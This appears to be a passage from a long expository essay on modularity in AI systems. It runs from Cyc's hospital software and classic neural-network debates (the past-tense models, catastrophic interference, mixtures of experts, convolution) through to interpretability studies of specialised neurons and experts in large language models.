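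Lenat later reported that the Cleveland work needed about 120,000 new statements, or 0.5% of the knowledge base, and that 95% of the statements Cyc used to answer questions were already in it. If so, the general knowledge was useful for a specialised job. But doctors had to help with the translation by choosing from fragments that Cyc suggested, and former employees have questioned whether some of Cycorp's customers needed common sense at all. An ordinary program built for one task might have done most of the work.

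Another project with the Cleveland Clinic shows where Cyc could be useful despite its search problem. Statistics had linked genetic mutations to diseases, but many of the links were accidental. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each link. For example, a mutation might affect a gene, which affects a protein, which after about ten more steps interferes with the bones and causes early osteoporosis. Such a chain often predicted something else, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in patients' records. Lenat and Marcus report that this search was exponentially faster than having Cyc suggest causes freely, because both ends of the chain were already known.

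Lenat died in 2023, but Cycorp is still in business. In 2026 it mainly advertises software for hospitals, for assigning billing codes, contesting rejected insurance claims, and deciding on a patient's level of care, length of stay and care after discharge. According to Cycorp's *The Next Generation of Enterprise AI*, more than 200 hospitals use the company's products.

Cycorp also makes strong claims about accuracy. Its *Hospital Advisor* promises forecasts of the care patients will need after discharge that are 90% accurate within six hours, and its *Leveling Charge Capture and Denials* promises billing codes that are 100% accurate. These advertisements don't explain how Cycorp measured the figures. The products may well be good, since hospital billing follows written rules and Cyc can give the reasons an insurer may demand for each charge. But success at these tasks would make Cyc a good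 expert system, and Lenat started the project because he thought expert systems knew too little outside their specialties.

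## Classic neural networks: one learning method, with and without built-in modules

While Lenat's team was writing statements for Cyc, other researchers were building neural networks, which start out knowing almost nothing and learn from examples. This approach, known as connectionism, became popular in the mid-1980s. Many of its supporters hoped one learning method would work for vision, language and much else, but critics thought networks would also need specialised parts. Researchers can build the same network with and without such parts and compare the two, which nobody can do with a brain.

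### How a layered network learns

A simple network has three layers of artificial neurons. The input neurons hold numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a picture. They connect to hidden neurons in the middle layer, and every connection has a strength, or weight. A hidden neuron multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and uses an S-shaped curve to turn the total into a number between 0 and 1. The output neurons do the same with the numbers from the hidden neurons. With enough hidden neurons and the right weights, such a network can approximate any way of sorting inputs into categories.

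Gradient descent is a way of finding those weights. Suppose a single connection to an output neuron has an incoming number of 2 and a weight of 0.5. If we leave out the S-shaped curve to keep the arithmetic simple, the output is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The correct answer is 3, so the error, measured as the square of the difference, is (3 − 1)² = 4.

With a weight of 0.51, the output would be 1.02 and the error about 3.92, so the error falls by roughly eight times as much as the weight rises. Calculus gives the exact slope, −2 × (3 − 1) × 2 = −8, and the minus sign means that a higher weight gives a lower error. In gradient descent, the size of each step is the size of the slope multiplied by a small number called the learning rate. If the learning rate is 0.05, the weight rises by 0.4 to 0.9, the output becomes 1.8, and the error falls to 1.44. Another step brings the error down to about 0.52. A learning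 rate of 0.3 would be too high, because the weight would jump to 2.9 and the error would rise to 7.84.

Training a real network changes all its weights a little at each step. Backpropagation finds the slope for every weight in one backward sweep through the layers, starting from the errors at the output.

### Training as a search through possible weights

Training is a search in Newell and Simon's sense. Each state is a complete set of weights, each move changes the weights, and the search succeeds when the error on the examples is low enough.

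A brute-force search of the weights would be hopeless. One famous network, which learned the past tenses of English verbs, had 211,600 weights. If each weight had only two values, there would be 2^211,600 combinations, a number with about 63,700 digits. The network learned its verbs in 84,000 training steps, using a simpler rule that also adjusts each weight in the direction that corrects the error.

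Following the slope takes so few steps because the slope gives a direction for every weight at once, so the program doesn't have to try alternatives. Like Newell and Simon's method for solving AX + B = CX + D, this is a search with a branching factor of one. It works because a small change to a weight makes only a small change to the output. Lenat's EURISKO lacked this advantage, since small changes to a heuristic's code usually produced nonsense. Gradient descent can still get stuck at a set of weights that every small change makes worse, even if a much better set exists.

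After training, the weights stay fixed. In a feedforward network, signals travel only from input to output, so the network produces its answer in a single pass. It does the same amount of arithmetic for every input and never compares one possible answer with another.

### The past-tense dispute

The past tense of English verbs was the best-known test of whether one general mechanism could replace two specialised ones. Most verbs add "-ed", but many common ones are irregular. Children often say "went" at first, then start saying "goed", and later return to "went". The standard explanation was that people have a rule for adding "-ed" and a separate memory for the exceptions. On this account, children say "goed" when they have learned the rule and apply it too widely.

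*On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) described a network that took a verb's stem as input and produced its past tense, without a rule or a separate memory for exceptions. It had 460 input units, 460 output units and no hidden layer. Each unit stood for three sound features in a row, such as a nasal sound, then a stop (a sound like "t" or "k"), then the end of the word.

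Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, then added 410 more, about four-fifths of them regular. The network used the same weights for regular and irregular verbs, and the new regular verbs strengthened the connections for "-ed" so much that it began adding "-ed" to irregular verbs it had previously got right, much as children do. It gradually recovered, and by the end it did well on almost all 420 verbs, according to the lecture notes *Artificial neural networks, child development and the 'U-shaped curve'* (2012).

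In 1988 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince published a critique of more than 100 pages. They pointed out that the network did badly on new verbs. It gave no answer for "jump", and its past tense of "mail" was "membled". It couldn't tell "ring" from "wring", which sound the same but have different past tenses, because it had no information about meaning.

Its way of encoding words also failed for some languages. The Australian language Oykangand has the words "algal" and "algalgal", which contain exactly the same three-sound sequences, so the network would treat them as one word. Pinker and Prince also thought the "goed" stage came from the training schedule. Rumelhart and McClelland had suddenly added hundreds of mostly regular verbs, and children's vocabularies don't grow like that.

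Later networks overcame some of these objections. In the early 1990s Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman added a hidden layer and enlarged the vocabulary gradually, and their network still made childlike mistakes. The computer scientist Charles Ling showed that a program that learned explicit rules did much better on new verbs than the existing networks, but a better network soon beat it. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell used a modern network that processes a word one sound at a time, which solves the problem with "algalgal". It got about 99% of new regular verbs right. But a year later Maria Corkery and colleagues found that this kind of network didn't match people's judgements about invented verbs very well, and that its answers varied between training runs.

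Pinker and Prince wanted to know how people learn the past tense, and had never claimed that networks couldn't learn it in principle. Prince and Pinker (1988) argued that supporters of networks had to defend either one particular kind of network, which makes predictions that might be wrong, or networks in general, which can learn almost anything. In the second case, the explanation would have to come from the rules that the network had learned to carry out.

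Some evidence about people favours the networks. Children acquire the regular past tense gradually, and a verb's sound and meaning both affect how people use it. McClelland and Patterson argue that if people had a rule, they should acquire it suddenly and apply it regardless of the verb's sound or meaning. McClelland was defending his own model, though, and a supporter of rules can reply that children may need time to learn when a rule applies. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut thought it unclear which side had won.

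The later networks show that the task doesn't require two mechanisms, even if people use two. The original network is weaker evidence that learning can work without built-in structure, because Rumelhart and McClelland designed its encoding of sounds by hand. Minsky pointed out in 1990 that even a seemingly neutral design contains assumptions about which things are similar. In this network, two verbs were similar if they shared sequences of three sounds.

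### Catastrophic interference

Rumelhart and McClelland kept training their network on old verbs while it learned new ones. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that without such repetition, a network can lose what it has learned. They trained a network on 17 sums that involve adding 1, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it answered them all correctly. Then they trained it on 17 sums that involve adding 2. After a single round of the new training, it could no longer answer the old sums properly. It even got worse at 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which were in both sets.

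In a second experiment, they compared a network with people who had learned two lists of word pairs, one after the other. After learning the second list, the people still remembered about half of the first, but the network had forgotten all of it.

McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference. It happens because the same weights store the old and new sums, and gradient descent adjusts them to reduce the error on the new sums only. Mixing old examples in with the new ones largely prevents the problem, but requires keeping the old examples. Another solution is to store different skills in different weights, which is an argument for modules.

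Two tasks can also interfere when a network learns them at the same time. If a hidden neuron connects to the outputs for both tasks, one task may require a higher weight and the other a lower one.

### What an object is and where it is

The brain seems to use one visual pathway, to the temporal lobe, mainly to identify objects, and another, to the parietal lobe, mainly to locate them. In *Why are “What” and “Where” Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?*, Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989) used small networks to test whether this division makes learning easier.

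Each picture was a grid of 5 × 5 points containing one of nine shapes in one of nine positions, which makes 81 pictures. Each network had to identify both the shape and the position. In some networks, every hidden neuron connected to all the outputs. In others, some hidden neurons connected only to the shape outputs and the rest only to the position outputs.

Split networks developed more efficient internal representations, but only when both groups had enough hidden neurons. *Receptive Field Characteristics That Allow Parietal Lobe Neurons to Encode Spatial Properties* (O'Reilly, Kosslyn and colleagues, 1990) likewise reports that a split network learned much more efficiently if the hidden neurons were divided in the right proportion. Position needed fewer hidden neurons because it was the easier task.

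This looked like a good explanation of why brains have separate pathways, until Bullinaria, in *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems*, repeated the test with other ways of measuring error. Bullinaria simulated the evolution of populations of 100 networks. The networks that learned all 81 pictures fastest had the most offspring, which inherited their division of hidden neurons with small random changes. Whether the networks evolved to be split depended on the error measure:

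| Error measure | Design that evolved | Learning speed |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Split | Slowest |
| Squared error with targets of 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0 and 1, as Rueckl and colleagues used | Split | Slow |
| Squared error with a small constant added to the slope | Shared | Fast |
| Cross-entropy | Shared | Fastest |

Cross-entropy is an error measure that penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the correct output is 1 and the actual output is o, squared error gives a correction proportional to (1 − o) × o(1 − o), where the factor o(1 − o) comes from the S-shaped curve. This is 0.125 when o is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when o is 0.01, even though the answer is much worse. So when one task pushes the other's output to the wrong extreme, the network takes a long time to recover. With cross-entropy, the correction is proportional to 1 − o, which is 0.99 when o is 0.01. Interference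 then does little harm, and both tasks can benefit from all the hidden neurons.

When Bullinaria let the error measure evolve too, the networks evolved almost pure cross-entropy and a fully shared design. The shared design remained best with anywhere from 9 to 1,000 hidden neurons. The split network's original advantage therefore came mostly from the use of a poor error measure.

Splitting became useful again when connections were scarce. When the networks were limited to half of the possible connections or fewer, nearly every hidden neuron evolved to serve only one task. Real brains have a far smaller fraction of the possible connections, so a shortage of connections may explain their separate pathways better than interference does. However, the simulated networks are very unlike brains. The best design also depended on the tasks, and for some pairs splitting was best even with unlimited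 connections. Bullinaria found no general way to predict which pairs these would be.

### Mixtures of experts

Rueckl and colleagues had decided in advance which neurons would do which task. In 1991 Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto built a system that learned to divide the two tasks by itself. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) presented an improved version, the original mixture of experts. It consists of several networks, called experts, and a gating network that sets how much each expert contributes to the answer.

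The gating network gives each expert i a score s_i and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

g_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n))

The output of the whole system is the weighted average of the experts' outputs:

y = g_1 y_1 + … + g_n y_n

Suppose two experts have scores of 1 and 0. Their shares are about 73% and 27%. If the first expert's output is 0.2 and the second's is 0.9, the combined output is 0.73 × 0.2 + 0.27 × 0.9, or about 0.39.

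During training, the experts compete for each example. Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, calculate how much credit each expert deserves when the correct answer is t:

r_i = g_i e^(−(t − y_i)²/2σ²) / (the sum of the same expression over all the experts)

Here σ² sets how quickly an expert loses credit as its error grows. If t is 1 and σ² is 0.05, the second expert in the example gets 99.5% of the credit, even though the gate had given the first a larger share. Training then moves the gate's shares towards these figures. It also corrects each expert in proportion to its credit, so the second expert learns from this example and the first hardly changes. The second expert will probably do better on similar examples, so small initial differences between the experts can grow into specialisation.

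Jacobs and Jordan tried the method on two tasks, identifying shapes and identifying positions. They used three experts, with 36 hidden neurons, 18 hidden neurons and none. An expert without hidden neurons can learn the positions but not the shapes. In every simulation, the system assigned the positions to this simplest expert and the shapes to one of the larger ones. The match is impressive, but an extra input indicated to the gate which task to do each time, so the system didn't have to learn that there were two.

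In another test, the system had to move a simulated robot arm along a path while the arm carried various objects. The gate received each object's label but not its weight. With six experts, the system learned much faster than a single network. Different experts came to handle light, medium and heavy objects, although nobody had programmed the system to group objects by weight.

Jacobs and colleagues also trained a mixture to tell vowels apart. It divided the problem into parts that very simple experts could solve. It was as accurate on new speakers as ordinary networks were, and needed about half as many passes through the training data. Some large language models now use a similar gate on a much larger scale.

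### When division hurts

Competition between experts can fail if one expert starts out slightly better at everything. That expert gets most of the credit and learns from most of the examples, so its lead grows. The others learn almost nothing, and the system ends up as a single network with some unused parts.

Even a successful division has the drawback that experts don't learn from each other's examples. If one expert recognises dogs and another recognises cats, both have to learn to detect ears and fur. A shared network can learn this once and use it for both animals.

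The boundaries between modules may also be in the wrong places. Suppose a gate sends outdoor photographs to one expert and indoor photographs to another. Both experts then have to learn to recognise dogs, each from only some of the photographs, and the indoor expert may fail to recognise a rare breed that appeared only in the outdoor ones during training. A designer who builds in the boundaries can make the same mistake, and training may be unable to correct it.

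### Convolution: structure that suits images in general

Designers can also build in structure without deciding which part does which job. The most successful example is convolution, which applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in an image. A filter that learns to detect vertical edges, for instance, can detect them anywhere in the image.

This greatly reduces the number of weights. A filter that covers 5 × 5 points fits into a 16 × 16 image in 144 positions. A layer with one neuron for each position needs only 25 weights if all the neurons share a filter. If every neuron had a separate weight for every point in the image, the layer would need 256 × 144, or 36,864. Sharing also lets a filter learn from an edge in one corner and recognise the same kind of edge in another.

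In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used convolution to read handwritten digits from US postcodes. Their network had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 separate weights. After training on 7,291 digits, it misread about 5% of 2,007 new ones.

Convolution builds in two assumptions: that nearby points are related, and that a pattern useful in one place is useful elsewhere. Gradient descent determines what each filter detects. The assumptions hold for faces, digits and most other things in pictures, so the same design works for many visual tasks. But they help little with data that has no meaningful spatial arrangement. If somebody scrambled the points of every image in the same way, a fully connected network would learn as well as before, while a convolutional network would lose its advantage.

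### When modular networks need fewer examples

Convolution lets a network learn from fewer examples because it matches a regularity in images. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) shows when separate modules can do the same.

Suppose a quantity depends on ten inputs, and we need to know it at ten values of each. In general there are 10^10 combinations, so learning from examples leads to a combinatorial explosion too. But if the quantity is a sum of ten parts, and each part depends on only one input, there are just 10 × 10, or 100, values to learn. A network with one module for each part could take advantage of this.

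Boopathy and colleagues proved a more general version in a simplified model of learning, which treats a network's output as a linear function of its weights. In this model, the number of examples an ordinary network needs grows exponentially with the number of independent dimensions along which the input can vary. A modular network doesn't need more examples as dimensions are added, provided that the task is a sum of parts and each module receives only a few of the dimensions. Real networks aren't linear in their weights, but the model's predictions matched many of the trends in their experiments.

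The experiments also showed that this advantage is hard to get in practice. In one, the networks had to learn sums of sine waves, each of which depended on one direction in the input. A modular network trained by ordinary gradient descent needed more examples than a network without modules. It had the right number of modules, but gradient descent failed to match them to the parts of the task.

Boopathy and colleagues therefore added a step before training. For each module, they looked for the direction that would let the network fit the examples with the smallest weights, assuming that a wrong direction would require large ones. With this step, the modular network needed fewer examples than an ordinary modular network or one without modules. On a harder version of the task, the error on new examples was 1.30 without modules, 0.56 with ordinary modules and 0.39 with the extra step.

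The method also worked on pictures. Boopathy and colleagues joined several small photographs into one input and trained the network to name everything in them. After the extra step, each module responded to a single photograph, even before training on the task began. The trained network could also handle combinations of objects that hadn't appeared together in training. But contrary to the theory, the number of examples it needed still rose with the size of the input. This is probably because large modular networks are hard to train.

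*A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that generate data. If several experts have each learned a separate kind of data, a system only has to learn how to combine them, which should take far fewer examples than training one large model on everything. The advantage shrinks as the experts' data overlap more. The argument compares upper limits on the number of examples, not the numbers that real systems need. The modular system's limit can also be very loose, because it grows in inverse proportion to the lowest probability the system gives any example, so a lowest probability of one in a thousand contributes a factor of 1,000.

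Both results assume that the modules fit the structure of the problem. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) points out that a designer can guarantee that a network has separate modules but not that they will specialise.

### Separate wiring and separate functions

Béna and Goodman found that the two halves of their two-digit networks specialised only when they had very few connections between them. The halves specialised less when the two digits were often the same, since recognising one digit then gave a good clue to the other. They also specialised much less when both halves received both digits. In that case, they specialised mainly when each half was too small to recognise both digits by itself.

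How the network produced its answer also affected how much its halves specialised. When each half had its own output and the more confident output decided the answer, one half often ended up making every decision. That half then needed information about both digits, so it specialised less. One could describe the halves as a decision-maker and an assistant, but the designers intended a different division of labour.

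Conversely, a network can have separate functions without having specialised neurons. Suppose one neuron carries a + b and another carries a − b, and the first task uses only a while the second uses only b. Disabling either neuron harms both tasks. But the neurons' sum is 2a and their difference is 2b, so an experimenter who removes the sum and leaves the difference alone will disrupt only the first task.

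Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such combinations in networks trained on 11 simple tasks. They compared two of the tasks: responding in the opposite direction to a signal, and judging which of two signals was stronger. They scored each ablation by how well it harmed one task while sparing the other.

In one type of network, 74% of the neurons had specialised in one of these two tasks, and disabling the right neurons gave a score of 0.59. In a second type, which used a different curve inside its neurons, only 30% had specialised. Earlier researchers had concluded from the same lack of specialised neurons that such networks had no modules. Disabling neurons in this second type gave a score of zero, but when Saha and colleagues removed combinations of neurons instead, the score rose to 0.37, or 0.47 when they chose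 the combinations more flexibly.

They found that image-recognition networks similarly separate what a picture shows from its artistic style. The second type of network still scores lower than the first, which means its functions overlap more. Researchers also have to choose in advance which two functions to separate, so they can't use the method to find a module that nobody has thought to look for.

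## Large language models: specialised parts that form in training

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. After "The keys on the table", for example, it should give "are" a higher probability than "is". Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together on an enormous amount of text, and later training teaches the model to follow instructions. Nobody assigns parts of the network to grammar, arithmetic or social reasoning, so any specialised parts must have formed during training.

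Most language models are transformers, like the chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained. A transformer is a stack of layers with the same design. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward block, a small network with one hidden layer, processes the result. The model produces each token in one pass through the stack, so all the search behind that token took place in training. It then adds the token to the text and starts again.

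### Attribution patching

Han and colleagues looked for specialised neurons in six open models with between 24 billion and 123 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). They collected 46 tasks and sorted them by the brain network each would probably engage in a person. Eight tested language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Twenty tested formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and predicting what a short computer program prints. Nine tested physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats or sinks, and nine tested social reasoning, such as how somebody feels after losing a competition.

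Every task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. "The keys on the table" needs "are", while "The key on the table" needs "is". Attribution patching estimates how much each neuron in the feed-forward blocks contributes to the difference. The score of neuron i is

attribution_i = (z_i^original − z_i^alternative) × ∂L/∂z_i

Here z_i is the neuron's activation (the number it passes on) for the original or the alternative problem. L measures how strongly the model's output favours the original problem's answer over the alternative's. The slope ∂L/∂z_i is the rate at which L changes as the neuron's activation rises.

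Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and each extra unit of activation raises the preference for "are" by 0.2. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. Another neuron might respond even more strongly to plurals without affecting the choice of verb, in which case its slope and score would both be zero.

One could measure a neuron's effect more directly by replacing its activation with its value from the alternative problem, running the model, and seeing how the answer changes. But these models have between 1.3 million and 2.5 million such neurons, so this would take more than a million runs for each pair of problems. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one run on each problem and one backward sweep, as in backpropagation. The estimates can be off because the formula assumes that the effect on the answer is proportional to the change in activation.

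### Overlap and ablation in six models

For each task, Han and colleagues listed the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores. For each pair of tasks, they then divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains, and all six models showed the same pattern.

An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain had roughly 23% of their top neurons in common. For tasks in different domains, the figure was about 6%, so the domains are clearly distinct. But even 6% is far more than the 0.1% that two lists drawn at random would have in common.

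Han and colleagues tested whether the neurons mattered by disrupting the top neurons for one task while the model did another. They gave each neuron the activation it would have had on the alternative version of the problem, so that it pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

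| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

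The evidence is strongest for language and weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in lost accuracy wasn't statistically significant.

The drops are so large partly because the disrupted neurons carried misleading information. In one model, Han and colleagues also tried setting the neurons to zero or to their average values. Accuracy in formal reasoning fell by 32.9 points with misleading values, but by only 8.0 with average values and 6.2 with zeros. Other domains lost less than a point with either milder method, so the damage was still specific. But the model could evidently do most of its formal reasoning without these neurons.

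They also asked this model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature, this time silencing many more neurons, the top 5% for a domain. Without its language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes and misspelt words. When its physical-reasoning neurons were silenced instead, it wrote fluently but drew wrong conclusions, such as that the heated band would return more closely to its original length. The two results resemble a pair of patients with opposite impairments, although each is a single answer to the same question.

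### GPT-2 and the control for word meaning

Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, such as those for people and feelings in social problems or objects and materials in physical ones. The overlaps might therefore reflect only what the problems are about, not how the model solves them.

Han and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, a much older and smaller model that can represent the meanings of words but can't do most of the reasoning tasks. It got both versions of a language problem right 77% of the time, close to the larger models' average. On the three kinds of reasoning, it did so only 3%, 5% and 9% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. It did worse than chance because it usually gave the same answer to both versions, so one was wrong. Its neurons separated language from everything else, but didn't clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning.

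This fits the idea that the finer divisions come from solving the problems. But attribution patching identifies neurons that change the answer from one version to the other, and GPT-2's answer mostly didn't change, so the method had little to find. GPT-2 is also 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models, so it differs from them in much more than its ability to reason.

In a more direct control for the tasks' wording, Han and colleagues had a clustering program sort the tasks into four groups using only the neuron overlaps. The groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. When the program used the similarity of the problems' words or sentences instead, the best score was 0.39.

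They also checked whether two tasks from the same domain shared more neurons than their wording would predict. The tasks did, but the excess was only about a third as large when they were compared by the meaning of whole sentences instead of by single words. So the meaning of the problems probably explains part of the pattern. Format might explain some of it too, since seven of the nine physical tasks used the same question and layout.

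### Beyond the top 0.1%

The divisions become much less sharp when the lists of neurons get longer.

| Neurons kept for each task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

Some of this is due to chance, because longer lists from the same pool overlap more. But two random lists of 5% would overlap by only about 2.6%, so most of the 10.2% is real sharing. A task's most important neurons are fairly specialised, and a much larger number of less important ones work on many kinds of task.

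The match with the brain also depends on choices that Han and colleagues made. They picked tasks to represent four domains and set the clustering program to make exactly four groups. A wider selection, including tasks for memory or planning, might have produced different boundaries. They also acknowledge that many of these tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner. For instance, they counted moral judgement as social reasoning based on general knowledge of the brain's theory of mind network. So the study shows that tasks neuroscientists would expect to cluster in the brain do cluster in language models.

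In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) made six versions of a language model, each specialised by a prompt or by extra training in one domain, such as numbers, space or social life. They used each version's internal activity to predict fMRI signals from people listening to or reading language. The version for a given domain tended to rank above the others at predicting the matching brain region. This was true on average in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and statistically significant in 12. Language models therefore seem to contain information that resembles activity in several specialised brain regions. The experiment doesn't show whether this information is in separate neurons within the model.

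### Studies with less tidy results

Neuroscientists find a person's language network by using brain imaging to compare activity for sentences with activity for lists of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison in 18 models and picked the units (artificial neurons) with the largest difference. Disabling these language-selective units harmed the models' language more than disabling the same number of other units did.

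The method seems to work less well for reasoning, where Han and colleagues describe the results as mixed. A follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), extended the tests to social and mathematical tasks in 16 models, some of which also process images. It compared the selected units with random units and with the least active ones.

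In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) doubt that the language-selective units form a language network. In many models, a few neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than those of others in the same layer. A method that looks for large differences in activation will tend to pick these neurons, and disabling them can ruin a model's performance on almost anything. This objection is weaker against the language neurons that Han and colleagues found, because disrupting those lowered scores in the other domains by only half a point.

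Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits, small sets of connections that can each do a task alone. To test a circuit, they replaced the activations outside it with ones from a different version of the problem, and required the model to keep at least 85% of its performance. They found circuits for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Half the tasks were about the form of language, such as giving the plural of an invented word. The others used language for something else, such as naming a country's capital or remembering which object is in which box.

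The circuits for different language tasks had a median overlap of only 15%, compared with 11% between language tasks and the others. If the models had a single language network like the brain's, the language circuits should have shared most of their connections. Hanna and colleagues also ran each task's circuit on other tasks, and this test separated the two groups more clearly. A language circuit typically recovered 11% of the model's performance on a different language task, while circuits run on tasks from the other group typically recovered 1% or 5%, depending on the direction. So circuits for similar tasks can partly substitute for each other even when they share few connections, although 11% is still very little.

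Han and colleagues may have found sharper divisions partly because they looked only at the most important neurons, whereas a circuit has to include everything a task needs. The circuits that Hanna and colleagues built from whole components included about a quarter of the model on average, and their circuits of single neurons were also large. Every feed-forward block was part of every circuit. Differences in the models and tasks probably also matter, since the later study used larger models and divided reasoning into three kinds.

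Coarser methods find even less of a match with human categories. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) studied three older models from the Llama family. Their modules are components of the model, each much larger than a neuron. They removed parts of the models to see which modules mattered for which test questions, and labelled each question with the skills it required. They then linked modules needed for similar skills in a network, and used a standard algorithm to divide it into communities, which are groups of modules with many links among themselves.

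Each community of modules had its own mixture of skills. But when Bhandari and colleagues grouped the skills in the same way, the groups didn't correspond to psychologists' categories, such as memory, language and social cognition. They then retrained only the community that matched a set of skills. Its weights changed more than those of an equally large random selection of modules, but accuracy was not clearly better, and retraining the whole model worked best.

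They conclude that skills are spread widely through a language model. This is compatible with the evidence for specialised neurons. Han and colleagues found neurons for all four domains side by side in the middle and later layers, while only language neurons were common in the early layers. A method that treats a large component as one unit will blend neurons for different domains, much as averaging over many people's brains blends the neighbouring parts of Broca's area.

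### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent language models have built-in parts, though their designers usually don't assign them roles. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of a single large one. A router scores the experts for each token, much like the gate in the 1991 system, but only the few highest-scoring experts run.

Developers use this design mainly because it reduces the computation needed to run a model. Command A+, a 2026 model from Cohere, has 218 billion parameters but uses only 25 billion of them for each token. The router picks 8 of the 128 experts in a layer, and one more expert always runs. Each token therefore takes roughly as much arithmetic as in an ordinary model with 25 billion parameters, though the computer still has to store all 218 billion.

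The experts don't have to match skills that people have names for. There are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 8 experts from 128, and the router makes a new choice in every layer. A skill such as algebra could depend on many combinations of experts, each of which also helps with other things.

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested this on Command A+. For each of six kinds of text (mathematics, code, general knowledge, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish), they identified the family of 16 experts that the router favoured most compared with its usual choices. They fixed these families before disabling any experts, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

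A family counted as a module if disabling it harmed its own subject more than disabling 16 random experts did, and harmed any other subject in its comparison group at most a third as much as its own. Languages were compared with other languages, and skills with other skills.

Only the Arabic family passed clearly. Disabling it raised the model's perplexity on Arabic text from 8.2 to 49. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so lower is better.) English was the next most affected language, with about a quarter of the effect on a logarithmic scale. The Spanish family met the one-third limit by 0.002, and the code family missed it by 0.009. Only the Arabic family still counted as a module under a stricter rule that allowed for statistical uncertainty.

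For mathematics, the answer depended on how Salomone and colleagues measured the damage. When they counted correct answers, disabling the mathematics family lowered the score on a mathematics test by 16 points and the score on a general test by 11, so the damage wasn't specific to mathematics. When they measured the probability the model gave to correct solutions, mathematics seemed to suffer much more than the other skills. The first result rests on very few questions, though, since the mathematics test had only 25 and a drop of 16 points is four of them.

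Salomone and colleagues say they can't explain why Arabic is special. They suggest that its distinct script and vocabulary make it easy for a router to recognise, while mathematics and code rely on shared reasoning. But Chinese also has its own script, and the Chinese family failed both versions of the test. Command A+ may also be unusual. In Qwen3-30B, another mixture-of-experts model, the router favoured many of the same experts for different languages, but far fewer of those experts for other tasks.

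Each layer of Command A+ is divided into 128 parts, called experts, and hardly any group of them matched a recognisable skill. The ordinary models in the study by Han and colleagues are not divided into experts, yet some of their neurons specialise in recognisable ways. The two studies used different models and tests, and a single expert contains many neurons, which may have different specialities. But the contrast suggests that specialised parts formed in training often do not follow the divisions engineers make to save computing.

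### Does the specialisation help?

General training can therefore produce specialised parts that nobody designed, but it doesn't follow that the models are good at reasoning because they have such parts. Ablation can show that certain neurons contribute to arithmetic, but not that the model would be worse at arithmetic if it used the same neurons for everything.

Han and colleagues think separation helps. To predict the last words of a detective novel, a model may need to work out who could have committed the crime, what motives they had and whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons did all this at once, the different kinds of information could get mixed up, and training could cause the kind of interference that McCloskey and Cohen found.

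This is plausible, but the study didn't test it. The study does give good evidence that specialisation can develop without a pressure to save energy. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and keeping most neurons quiet during any one task saves some of it. A transformer does the same arithmetic however many of its neurons are active, and its training doesn't penalise activity, yet specialised neurons still formed.

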